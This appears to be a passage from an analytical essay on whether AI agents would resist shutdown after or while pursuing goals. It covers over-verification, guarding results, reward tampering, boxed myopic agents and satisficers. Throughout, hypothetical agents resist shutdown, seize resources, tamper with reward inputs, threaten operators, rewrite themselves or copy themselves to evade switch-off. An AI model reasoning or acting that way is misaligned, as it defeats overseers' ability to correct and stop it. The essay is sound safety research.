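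Once an agent has made the easy checks, resolving its remaining doubts tends to require more elaborate ones. Over-verification is repeatedly checking an apparently achieved result, using more and more resources. In Bostrom's extreme example, a superintelligence builds computers to look for errors nobody has thought of. An agent that takes resource use into account will stop sooner than the table suggests, because further checks use more resources and bring less benefit. If an agent ignores resource use, the same pattern leads it from recounting paperclips to taking over other people's computers.

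The possibility of hallucination gives the agent less reason to keep checking than it seems to, because a doubt adds to the value of checking only if the agent could do something about it. If the agent has imagined a million paperclips but could discover this and make real ones, the possibility is worth checking. But if it is so deluded that it would also imagine the result of every check, checking would not help.

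### How strong a reason to survive this is

All the possible checks together are worth 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.00009 + ... = 0.01, the same as the residual doubt. Even a perfect check followed by a perfect repair helps only if the delivery has failed, and the robot gives that a probability of 0.01. So staying on to check can't be worth more than the residual doubt multiplied by the value of the goal.

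In the corridor, staying on was worth 0.9 to this robot. After the delivery it is worth at most 0.01, so even quite a small cost of resisting shutdown is now enough to outweigh it. The slight preference for switching off on request, worth 0.02, would be enough to stop the robot going back to look. (This counts only doubts about whether the coffee arrived. Threats to the coffee afterwards could be a separate reason to stay.)

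The limit doesn't help if an agent that has finished loses nothing by resisting, which may be the case. Even the very small gain left to it then favours resistance. The risk of failing doesn't deter the agent either, because if it resists and fails, it is switched off, as it would have been anyway.

Thorstad argues that, without substantial further assumptions, the usual reasoning about self-preservation does not show that machines would be catastrophically hard to shut down. For an agent that has only checking left to do, the main extra assumption is that neither checking nor resisting shutdown has any downside by the agent's own standards.

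The costs in the table will stop an agent from checking only if they are part of its own goals, and the designers may have to put them there. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* says that no one would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. The bill gives the owner a reason to switch the machine off, but it gives the machine a reason to accept being off only if the machine also cares about the bill.

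In a summary of Bostrom's argument written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher admitted that he didn't know what to make of it. Bostrom seemed to treat the risks as significant however far-fetched they were, and Danaher found it hard to decide what standard to apply to claims about what an advanced AI might do. The calculation partly resolves this difficulty. An agent weighs a far-fetched possibility by its probability, so it will act on a one-in-a-trillion chance only if acting sacrifices less than a trillionth of the goal's value. That could be true of a superintelligence nobody can oppose, but it is hard to see why it would be true of an office robot.

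### Checking before finishing

All this assumes that the agent finishes first and checks afterwards. Another commenter on the reading group's post imagines an agent that checks first. Its goal is to make exactly ten paperclips and then shut down, with no penalty for taking a long time or using a lot of resources. Someone might interrupt it if it started right away, and it knows that it isn't very good at telling whether it has made ten. So it takes over the planet, surrounds a paperclip factory with defences and checks the design many times. When the universe is running short of usable energy, it makes ten paperclips and shuts down for good.

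The commenter concedes that the probabilities might not favour this plan, but thinks they are more likely to if the AI is more powerful. They would favour it only if the agent were more likely to succeed at taking over the planet than at making ten paperclips before anybody stopped it, which would be strange for most machines.

But an agent that postpones finishing is a more serious problem than one that rechecks, because its goal is still unachieved. Suppose the coffee robot could raise its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 by rehearsing the route for a year. It would gain only 0.04, but for that whole year nearly the full value of the coffee would depend on nobody switching it off, and the completion argument would not apply. A small penalty for delay would prevent such a long rehearsal. At 0.001 per day, the robot would have no reason to rehearse for more than 50 days, even if rehearsal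 made success certain.

### When checking can't change anything

In another footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of information as the expected value of the decisions an agent would make with the information, minus the expected value of those it would make without it. Information therefore has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. He doesn't apply this to the 32 paperclips, but it limits the scope of that argument.

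Checking had value in the table only because the robot could fix a mistake. Suppose the coffee machine has broken down since the delivery and there is no other coffee in the building. However much the robot doubts that the cup reached the right desk, nothing it found there would change what it did next. The check therefore has no value, and wouldn't give the robot a reason to stay on even if it took no time or energy.

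A deadline has the same effect, and checking becomes pointless slightly before it. Suppose the coffee is due by noon, a check takes one minute, and fetching a replacement takes five. The robot has no reason to start a check after 11:54, because it couldn't correct a mistake in time.

Bostrom mentions that the formal definition assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake. A robot that wanted to know whether it had succeeded would have a reason to go back and look in the afternoon. So would a robot with another delivery tomorrow, if finding today's cup on the wrong desk would help it do better. But the second robot still has work to do, so the third premise of the completion argument fails for it, not the fourth.

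### Other things to do

People rarely keep checking things forever. Someone who has locked the front door may go back once to try the handle, but then they go to work, partly because more checking would take time from their other aims. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thinks a sensibly designed mind would behave the same way because it would have many goals and a penalty for each new piece of information it gathered.

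The robot that liked to record the corridor temperature shows how this would work. Each reading was worth 0.001 to it once weighted, and it could take one per period. If a check also takes a whole period, the robot has to give up a reading to make one. The first check, at 0.009, is worth more than a reading. The second, at 0.0009, is worth slightly less. So the robot checks the coffee once and then goes back to its thermometer. (This assumes that it discounts late coffee in the same way as late readings. Otherwise it might keep putting off even the first check.)

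The competing aim prevents over-verification here, but the robot doesn't switch itself off. It keeps taking readings, because that aim can never be completed. A competing aim that could be completed would stop limiting the checking once the robot had achieved it, and the robot would then have doubts about that aim too. A robot that had delivered coffee, posted a letter and locked a door, and had nothing else to do, could spend its time checking the desk, the postbox and the door in turn. Having several finishable goals therefore at best postpones the problem until the agent has achieved the last of them.

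An agent with a repeated goal can lose future successes by checking too much. Suppose a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips every year. Each successful year is worth 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, all the coming years together are worth about 9. After a few recounts, the machine puts the chance that this year's batch is wrong at 0.00001. It could seize every computer in the city to check again, but it would gain at most 0.00001. If there is one chance in 10,000 that people would respond by destroying it, the expected loss is 0.0009, or 90 times as much. The machine therefore does better to leave the computers alone and start on next year's paperclips.

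An annual quota makes the machine less likely to do something drastic to get a recount, but more likely to resist being switched off. It has 9 at stake at this point, compared with 0.00001 if it had been asked for a single batch.

### Milk as soon as possible

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She seems to have no need to make herself more intelligent, invent new technology or hoard resources. Doing any of those things would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

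The example supports Gallow's distinction between what would be useful for an agent to have and what it would be rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his aims, but he probably won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, more certainty about the milk might be useful to Sia without being worth the trouble. Some people reply that the trouble would be negligible for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low is already assuming something about her desires. The same objection applies to Bostrom's "nothing to be lost", because if Sia could want almost anything, we can't assume that she doesn't mind endless recounting.

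The milk example is convincing about what Sia does on the way to the store, but not about what she does after she gets back. Once she has apparently delivered the milk, checking no longer keeps anyone waiting. If she left it at the wrong house, the sooner she finds out, the sooner the right person gets some milk. So she still has a reason to check, and "as soon as possible" only means she should do it quickly.

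Her reason weakens with time. Suppose the milk loses a tenth of its remaining value with each minute of delay. After an hour it is worth about 0.0018 of its original value. With a residual doubt of 0.01, staying on to correct a mistake would then be worth at most 0.000018. That is tiny but still more than zero, so an agent that loses nothing by checking would keep checking.

If the goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, checking would have exactly zero value after ten minutes, however unsure she was. "Bring one quart of milk" limits the scale of the goal and "as soon as possible" adds urgency, but neither sets a time after which nothing more can count. A goal needs a limit on time as well as scale to guarantee that the reason to check ends. Grace makes a similar but weaker suggestion that short time horizons, and goals that need few resources, should make long-term investment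 in infrastructure less worthwhile relative to doing the job directly.

Gallow mainly argues by imagining that Sia's desires are chosen at random and asking which choices they would tend to favour; he doesn't claim that one example refutes Bostrom. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, but he does find one towards choices that leave less to chance. Checking and repairing a result seems to fit that description, so it may be the part of Bostrom's worry that holds up best. But this bias only makes such choices somewhat more likely when we know nothing about what the agent wants, so it doesn't tell us how many times a given agent would check or whether it would ever stop.

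### An agent told to be 99 per cent sure

Since an agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, its designers might ask for less, such as making 32 paperclips with a probability of at least 99 per cent. At first, this seems to leave the same problem. The agent can't be certain that the probability is 99 per cent, so it would have to check that, and then check whether it had done so correctly.

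An agent can be 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded without knowing that it is 99 per cent sure, so stopping at that threshold doesn't require an endless series of checks on its own certainty. A thermostat turns off the heating when its sensor reaches 20 degrees, and it doesn't need a belief about whether the sensor has reached 20 degrees. In the same way, a program can contain an instruction to halt when its probability of success passes 0.99, and it will halt then even if nothing in it represents the fact that the number has passed 0.99.

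The instruction to halt at a probability of 0.99 works as long as it stays in place. But if the agent otherwise wants the paperclips to exist with the highest possible probability, it would prefer reaching 0.999 to halting at 0.99. If it could rewrite its own program, it would therefore have a reason to delete the instruction. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has similarly argued that agents built to accept "good enough" would want to become maximisers.

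Designers might try to prevent this by making the threshold part of the goal, so that the agent wants only to be 99 per cent sure. But then its goal is about its own confidence instead of paperclips or coffee, and there are easier ways to become confident than doing the job well.

Suppose the coffee robot has this goal and is 95 per cent sure. If it goes back to the desk and sees the cup, its confidence will rise above 0.99, but if the desk is empty, its confidence will fall sharply. By the rules of probability, its average confidence after an honest check must still be 0.95, so no honest check can give it more than about a 96 per cent chance of reaching the threshold (0.95 ÷ 0.99). Overwriting the stored number with a 1 would work every time. A robot that was already 99.2 per cent sure would have a reason not to look at the desk, because it would already be above the threshold and looking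 could take it below.

The robot might need some effort to deceive itself. If it painted a cup on its camera lens and remembered doing so, it wouldn't treat the picture as evidence. It would also have to erase the memory, or else directly change the number that represents its belief. Many simple machines can't do either. But the more control an agent has over its own workings, the worse an idea it is to give that agent a goal about what it believes.

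Penalizing the agent for each check avoids both problems. Its goal is still to get coffee onto the desk, so it gains nothing by fooling itself, and it stops when the expected benefit of another check is smaller than the penalty. The goal "Make 32 paperclips and then halt as quickly as possible" does this by penalizing time. The penalty has to cover any checks the agent gets other machines to make. Otherwise, it could build a second machine to do the counting and halt on schedule while that machine kept counting.

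AI agents already make mistakes about whether they have finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents in repeated steps, cites work by Chen and colleagues on agents that act through a physical or simulated body. They distinguished between the environment reaching the goal state and the agent deciding that it was finished. Systems that did about equally well at reaching the goal differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some agents achieved the goal but didn't recognise or report it, while others reported success without having achieved it. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished has the opposite problem to over-verification, because it stops when another check would be well worth making.

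*Bounded Loops* proposes moving the decision from the agent to a separate check whose result the agent can't alter. That would also stop an agent from reaching its threshold by changing the record. The separate check will sometimes pass a failed result, as the robot's checks did one time in ten, so its error rate still needs measuring. An outside check can end the agent's run, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. If the program had stopped the coffee robot when the robot was 99 per cent sure, staying on would still have been worth up to 0.01 to the robot.

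## Would it stay on to guard the result?

Suppose the coffee robot is certain that it has delivered the cup to the right desk. A cleaner could still clear the cup away ten minutes later. The completion argument's fifth premise, that nothing can undo the achievement, is therefore separate from its premise about certainty. If the fifth premise is false, the robot may have a reason to stay and guard the cup.

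A robot that stands at the desk watching the cup could be either checking or guarding. Checking reduces its doubt about what has already happened, while guarding protects the cup from what might happen next. The reason to check weakens over time because each check leaves less doubt, but the reason to guard doesn't weaken in this way, since guarding the cup tonight doesn't make it any safer tomorrow night.

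### Planting a tree and keeping a tree

A threat matters to an agent only if the agent's goal covers the time when the threat could do damage. Suppose a robot has planted a tree in a courtyard. If its goal was to plant a tree there once, it has no reason to guard the tree, however fragile, because a storm that kills the tree next year can't change the fact that the robot planted it. If its goal was for a tree to be growing there in ten years, it does have a reason to guard the tree, because the tree could die before then.

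So whether the fifth premise holds depends more on the goal than on the tree. It holds automatically for the first robot, but it would hold for the second only if nothing could kill the tree.

Someone who says "plant a tree" probably wants the tree to live. A robot that takes the words literally is easy to switch off once the tree is planted, but the tree may then die. One that understands what the person wanted takes better care of the tree, and so has a reason to stay on for years. Making an agent better at understanding instructions can therefore unintentionally give it a stronger reason to survive.

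### What ten years of guarding is worth

Suppose an unguarded tree has a 0.05 chance of dying in any year, and a guarded one has a 0.01 chance. Nobody can replace a dead tree, and the robot never breaks down. The chance that the tree is alive after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, if the robot is off, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if it stays on. If a living tree is worth 1 to the robot, the value of staying on is the difference between the unrounded chances, about 0.31.

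| The robot's goal | Chance of success if off | Chance of success if on | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a tree once (already done) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A living tree in 1 year | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
| A living tree in 10 years | 0.599 | 0.904 | 0.306 |
| A living tree in 40 years | 0.129 | 0.669 | 0.540 |
| A living tree in 100 years | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.360 |

The value is highest at about 40 years. Beyond that it falls, because even a guarded tree will probably have died.

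Guarding the result is a much stronger reason to survive than checking, which was worth at most 0.01 to the coffee robot. A slight preference for switching off on request was enough to outweigh checking, but it would make almost no difference to a robot with 0.306 at stake.

The robot's reason to stay weakens as the date approaches. If the tree is still standing with five years left, staying on is worth about 0.18. With one year left it is worth 0.04, and once the ten years are over it is worth nothing. If the robot instead values every year of the tree's life equally, with no end date, the reason doesn't weaken. An unguarded tree will live 19 more years on average and a guarded one 99, so staying on adds an average of 80 years to the tree's life, and the same will be true next year if the tree is still alive.

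But if the robot could replace a dead tree with a fully grown one in an afternoon, and cared only whether a tree was there in ten years, it could spend almost the whole decade switched off. It would only need someone to switch it on again shortly before the date. It would have a reason to resist permanent shutdown but hardly any reason to resist a long pause.

### Defences without end

An agent with a reason to guard something also has to decide how well to guard it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have a reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe even if it cared only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. It could use them to work out better ways of using the region and to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it. Each addition would bring much less benefit than the one before, but Bostrom thinks the process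 might well continue indefinitely, because more resources would take less and less effort to get.

Self-replicating space probes would reduce the resources an agent needs to expand. The agent would need to build and launch only one working probe, which would then copy itself using whatever materials it found. Bostrom assumes that the technology is mature and that the regions the probes reach are uninhabited. He grants that expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent that lacked such technology or whose competitors had already taken the resources.

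But using fewer resources for each new layer of defence isn't enough to keep the agent adding them forever. Suppose the agent has a 0.01 chance of losing its region, which is worth 1 to it, and each new layer halves that chance. The first layer is worth 0.005 to the agent, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth 0.000625. If each layer takes resources worth 0.001, the agent builds three and stops. It also stops after three if the first layer takes 0.001 and each later one takes a tenth less than the one before. It continues forever only if the resources needed fall about as fast as the benefits, which here means halving each time.

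Self-replicating probes could meet this condition, since later layers might require almost nothing from the agent after the first launch. The agent would then only have to decide whether the launch was worth it. All the layers together can't gain it more than 0.01, so if the launch were a bigger loss than that by the agent's own standards, it wouldn't build any defences this way.

Bostrom argues that caring less about the distant future need not make an agent stop expanding, because discounting applies to the resources it will spend as well as to the benefits. If the agent sends out another probe 100 million years from now, the same factor reduces the present value of both what the probe uses and what it brings back, so discounting doesn't change which is greater. A very high discount rate could still discourage the first investment, where the agent spends resources now and benefits later.

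Defences can also endanger the agent that builds them. Bostrom observes that an all-powerful agent that wasn't sure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within. A huge population of self-copying machines seems likely to be one such technology. If each new layer of defence adds a small risk, the agent should stop when the next layer would add more risk than it removes.

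### Agents that want reward

Some agents have their own supply of reward to guard. In reinforcement learning, reward usually arrives step by step. An agent that tries to maximize its total reward over a long future isn't finished when it gets the maximum today, because tomorrow's reward also counts toward the total. Keeping the supply secure is therefore a maintenance task, even if people set up the reward for a job with a clear end.

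Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne develop this into an argument that such an agent could end in catastrophe in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from past experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

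Cohen gives the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the trouble.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the idea that reward depends on something like the camera.
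4. It can test that idea at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to care about the camera. The last two imply that it could seize and keep control of the camera, although people would try to stop it.

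Taking control once wouldn't be enough. One of the interviewers suggested that the agent could alter its own code to keep its reward at the maximum, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so the agent would also have to secure the computer against them. He expects it would build a defence against comets too, if that raised its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. He imagines it using all the energy it can get to build a fortress around its reward, including energy that people need to grow food.

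His comet example does involve a tradeoff, though he doesn't work it out. Suppose a comet would destroy all the reward of those million years. The defence reduces the chance of this by 0.0000009, which is worth about 0.9 of a year's reward, so the agent should build it only if building it means giving up less reward than that. An agent that already gets full reward while it builds would give up none, so Cohen's prediction follows if using energy doesn't reduce its reward in any other way.

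The guarding depends less on the assumptions about the camera than the argument's structure suggests. Another interviewer asked whether the real problem was just the risk of someone intervening later. Cohen answered that an agent convinced that only the box mattered would do good things by definition, but might still seek power to make sure everything went well. So the agent's belief about the source of its reward determines what it guards, but it has a reason to guard because it cares about reward over a long future. Cohen agrees that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards shouldn't behave this way.

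The main published objection is that a trained agent might not want reward at all, as Drexler also warned. The interviewers cite *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post by Alex Turner, and compare training to breeding dogs. A breeder who always picks the best-performing dog can end up with dogs that perform very well, though none of them knows about the breeder's criterion or wants to meet it.

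Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out what raises the score and then do that, which he thinks amounts to deliberately maximising reward. The example shows that such an agent must pay attention to its score, but not that it wants the score for its own sake. A student might study exactly how examiners award marks because she wants to become a doctor. Whether she would break into the examiners' office to get the marks depends on why she wants them.

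Cohen doesn't claim that the assumptions always hold. He thinks the third would fail for a program that only plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving computers on planet Earth. In the essay, he gives deliberately optimistic estimates for very advanced agents whose developers make no special effort to avoid the assumptions. Even so, he puts only a 10 per cent chance on at least one assumption failing for every such agent. This is one researcher's judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and readers who accept Turner's objection would choose a very different number.

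### Reward that counts only inside a room

If the trouble comes from caring about a long future, designers could try to build an agent that cares only about a short one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes such a design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

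BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected reward for the rest of the current episode. If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0, and the agent is at step j, it maximises the expected value of:

r(j) + r(j + 1) + ... + r(m − 1)

The sum includes no reward from the next episode. In an episode of 100 steps, BoMAI can still earn up to 40 more reward after the first 60, so it has a reason to keep running and to keep the operator in the room. After the last step it can earn no more, so the operator could switch it off and it would lose nothing by its own standards, even if another episode were due to start the next morning.

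This is a deadline goal for reward. The deadline alone wouldn't prevent drastic action beforehand, so the operator works in a sealed room. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through him, and only after he leaves. By then he has already given all the reward for the episode, so BoMAI can't increase it by gaining power over the outside world.

This reasoning depends on BoMAI's model of the world. BoMAI plans using whichever model it finds most probable, and that model might wrongly make this episode's reward depend on events outside the room. To prevent this, the design penalises models that use more memory. The safety proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a true one. As indirect support, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, and found that those for larger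 environments used more memory. This is consistent with the assumption but falls far short of testing it.

The proof also applies only in the limit, after the agent has had enough experience. Before then, the paper has only an informal argument that BoMAI would first learn that opening the door ends its reward, and only much later learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same gap. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

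The design also doesn't make the agent harmless during an episode. BoMAI could threaten the operator with damage outside the room unless he gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI would need the operator to carry out the threat, and he could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he left.

People want agents for long jobs, and that may be the larger difficulty. Cohen thinks, according to his essay on the 2022 argument, that the room could work if it severely restricted the operator's movements and had many tripwires to end the episode when anything threatened the seal. But he admits that setting it up would be an ordeal, and he doesn't expect many developers to do it unless the law requires it.

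### Does the agent have to be the guard?

The figures for the tree assume that nothing will protect it if the robot is off, but a fence might protect it just as well. If a fence alone cuts the yearly risk to 0.01, and the robot can't improve on that, the tree has about a 0.90 chance of surviving ten years either way. Staying on then has no value, although the robot still cares about the tree as much as before. If the fence leaves a yearly risk of 0.02 instead, the tree's chance without the robot is about 0.82, and staying on is worth about 0.09.

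A substitute entirely removes an agent's reason to stay only if the agent would add nothing to the protection. A fence that guards the tree as well as the robot does may not meet that condition, because two guards may be better than one. Suppose the fence and the robot each stop four out of five threats, independently of each other. Together they reduce the yearly risk from 0.05 to 0.002, and the tree's chance of surviving ten years rises from about 0.90 with the fence alone to about 0.98. Staying on is then worth about 0.08 to the robot.

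The robot could also put up the fence itself, so that the tree stays protected without it. If it expects someone to switch it off at five o'clock, it may do better to spend the afternoon building the fence than defending its off switch.

A software agent can also leave a successor with the same goal. Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals unchanged is in a sense even more fundamental to such an agent than surviving. He suggests that for some purposes it might be better to count such agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, if an old robot handed its tree over to a new robot with the same goal, the two would be a single agent that was still running.

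The robot has to trust that its successor will share its goal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the owners will give the new robot a different goal and leave the tree unguarded, the tree's chance of surviving falls from about 0.90 to 0.87. Staying on now adds about 0.03 to that chance. The robot could gain the same 0.03 by making sure its successor had the right goal, and then accept shutdown. In tests, it might therefore readily let people switch it off but try to influence how they program its replacement.

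*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI skilled at hacking could copy itself to many computers across the internet, which would make it much harder to turn off. If all the copies pursue the same result, each may have almost no reason to avoid shutdown because the others will carry on. People could then switch off one copy without resistance, but this would achieve very little.

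Replacement works differently for an agent that wants reward for itself, because a successor can protect the reward supply but can't receive the reward on the agent's behalf. The agent could still build a helper to guard both the supply and the computer it runs on. In an essay, Cohen considers such a helper when discussing a proposed off switch, which makes the agent plan as if nobody could press it. The agent would have no reason to disable this switch, but it could still foresee someone unplugging it or bombing the building, so it would prefer a plan that didn't rely on its continued input. Even if people switched off the original agent, they would still face a powerful helper, which might go on guarding the reward supply of a computer that was no longer running.

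## Does aiming for "good enough" remove the reason to survive?

An agent that keeps checking or guarding its result is trying to slightly increase the chance that it has achieved its goal. Designers might avoid this by building an agent that settles for "good enough", but that phrase covers several different designs.

- A limited task, such as bringing one cup of coffee, restricts what counts as success. It doesn't affect how the agent chooses between ways of succeeding.
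- A capped utility function stops rising at some point. If the cap is ten cups, an eleventh adds nothing, but the agent still takes the action with the highest expected utility.
- A satisficing rule changes how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set standard. The economist Herbert Simon described this kind of choice in 1956.

An agent can have some of these features without the others. A satisficer can have an open-ended goal, for example if it values every paperclip equally but accepts any plan that should produce at least 100. The one-cup robot is a maximiser, even though its task is limited and its utility is capped. No outcome is worth more than 1 to it.

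### A ceiling on utility

Suppose someone asks the coffee robot to shut down while it is in the corridor. A colleague will probably bring the coffee instead, so the robot's expected utility is 0.92 if it accepts shutdown and 0.99 if it resists. The value of staying on is therefore 0.07, and a maximiser will resist if it loses nothing by doing so. The cap doesn't change this, because it limits only the value of a success, and the robot can still gain by making success more likely until it is certain.

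A cap does discourage gambling on huge, unlikely gains. Suppose a robot that values every cup equally can either shut down and leave ten cups behind, or resist for a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a million cups, with no cups if it fails. Without a cap, resisting is worth 1,000 and shutting down is worth 10. With a cap at ten cups, resisting is worth 0.01 and shutting down is still worth 10. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists bounded utility among the simple ways to make an agent less willing to take resources from people for gains elsewhere. That seems reasonable for huge, unlikely gains, but a bound wouldn't stop the robot in the corridor from resisting for a gain of 0.07.

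### A standard that several options can meet

If the robot is a satisficer with a standard of 0.90, accepting shutdown and resisting it are both good enough, so the theory doesn't predict which it will do. With a standard of 0.95, only resisting is good enough. A designer who raises the standard to get more reliable coffee could therefore unintentionally make the robot resist shutdown.

The robot's options change after the delivery. Suppose it then assigns a probability of 0.01 to having failed, and staying on for one more check would raise its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999.

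| Robot | In the corridor (off 0.92, on 0.99) | After the delivery (off 0.99, on 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Resists | Resists |
| Satisficer, standard 0.90 | Either | Either |
| Satisficer, standard 0.95 | Resists | Either |
| Satisficer, standard 0.995 | Neither is good enough | Resists |

For the robot with a standard of 0.95, finishing the job makes shutdown acceptable even though some doubt remains. The completion argument applies to a maximiser only if it is certain it has succeeded, but this robot only has to be 95 per cent sure. The robot with a standard of 0.995 has to check once. If the check confirms the delivery, shutting down is worth about 0.999 and becomes acceptable too.

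A satisficer may still have to guard its result. The robot whose goal was a living tree in ten years had about a 0.60 chance of success if it was off and 0.90 if it stayed on. If it required a 0.90 chance, it would have to stay on after planting the tree, but if it required only 0.50, it could accept shutdown.

Where the table lists "Either", the robot still has a reason to survive, because staying on would serve its goal slightly better, by 0.07 in the corridor and 0.009 after the delivery. The satisficing rule doesn't make it act on that difference, so its choice depends on something else in its program. If the robot takes the first acceptable option it considers, and it considers carrying on first, it will carry on.

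Designers could instruct each robot to accept shutdown whenever shutting down is good enough. The robot with a standard of 0.90 would then switch off when asked in the corridor, and the one with a standard of 0.95 would do so after the delivery. To get the same result from a maximiser, designers would have to make obedience worth more to it than whatever it gains by staying on.

The rule doesn't specify what to do when no option is good enough, as in the corridor with a standard of 0.995. A natural fallback is to take the best option available, which makes the agent behave like a maximiser until it reaches its standard. With a standard that high, the robot would resist shutdown until it reached the desk.

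### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximisers if they can rewrite themselves. His example satisficer values each paperclip equally and is satisfied with an expected total of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, it neither makes more nor obsessively counts the ones it has.

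His argument has three steps:

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser in charge.
2. If a satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it can also meet the standard by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that.
3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way.

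Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would punish the agent for being a maximiser. The argument also depends on the new agent keeping the old one's utility function and abilities, and on the rewriting being unlikely to go wrong. An agent that couldn't edit its own program might build a separate maximiser instead. One commenter on the post warns that this maximiser could carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied.

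The second step shows only that the agent's rule permits it to become a maximiser. In the corridor, a robot with a standard of 0.90 could rewrite itself and resist shutdown, which scores 0.99, or accept shutdown, which scores 0.92. Both options meet its standard, and its rule doesn't favour the higher score. Another commenter makes this objection, saying that an agent already above its standard has no incentive to change.

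The third step provides an incentive only if effort counts against the satisficer's goal or the satisficer happens to consider simple options first, because otherwise it has no reason to prefer an easier plan. The second condition is realistic, since a program searching for an acceptable plan may well try short ones before long ones. How worried we should be therefore depends on how the agent searches, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify.

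An agent below its standard usually doesn't need to rewrite itself as a maximiser, because it can make the decisions a maximiser would make. But a commenter invented a game show where it must. Sally, a satisficer, has a standard of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. Choosing at random between the 9 and the 10 would raise her average to only 8.75. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, so she has to rewrite herself before the toss to meet her standard.

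Sally runs into trouble because she judges each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, turning down the 9 would meet her standard and she could remain a satisficer. Armstrong added the case to his post and concluded that a satisficer of this second kind would often behave like a maximiser. That is true when only the best strategy meets the standard, but one commenter points out that when several do, the agent can still use its original way of choosing between them.

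The discussion under the post also shows that the exact form of the standard matters. Armstrong's agent would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly make none. Capping the value of each outcome at 9 rules this out. But then the agent can reach an expected utility of 9 only if it is certain to make at least nine paperclips, so its standard has to be slightly below the cap.

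Another variation gives the agent a reason to be off. The agent must meet its standard now and never let its expected utility fall below that standard later. According to one reply, it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it met the standard, for the same reason that the robot with a confidence threshold would avoid looking at the desk. This would make the agent easy to stop, but it would also ignore mistakes it could easily have fixed.

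### Counting the ways to stay on

A satisficer that never rewrites itself might still tend to avoid shutdown, because there are more ways to stay on than to be off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal agents in simplified environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that aren't optimal.

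One example uses the video game Pac-Man. The character can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives in four of the six, those where a piece of fruit has the utility of 10.

Now suppose Pac-Man is a satisficer with a standard of 3 who picks at random between acceptable outcomes. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0, so he always survives. In the other four, one fruit is worth 0, and he is equally likely to die or reach the other fruit. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two assignments, equally likely in four, and never less likely.

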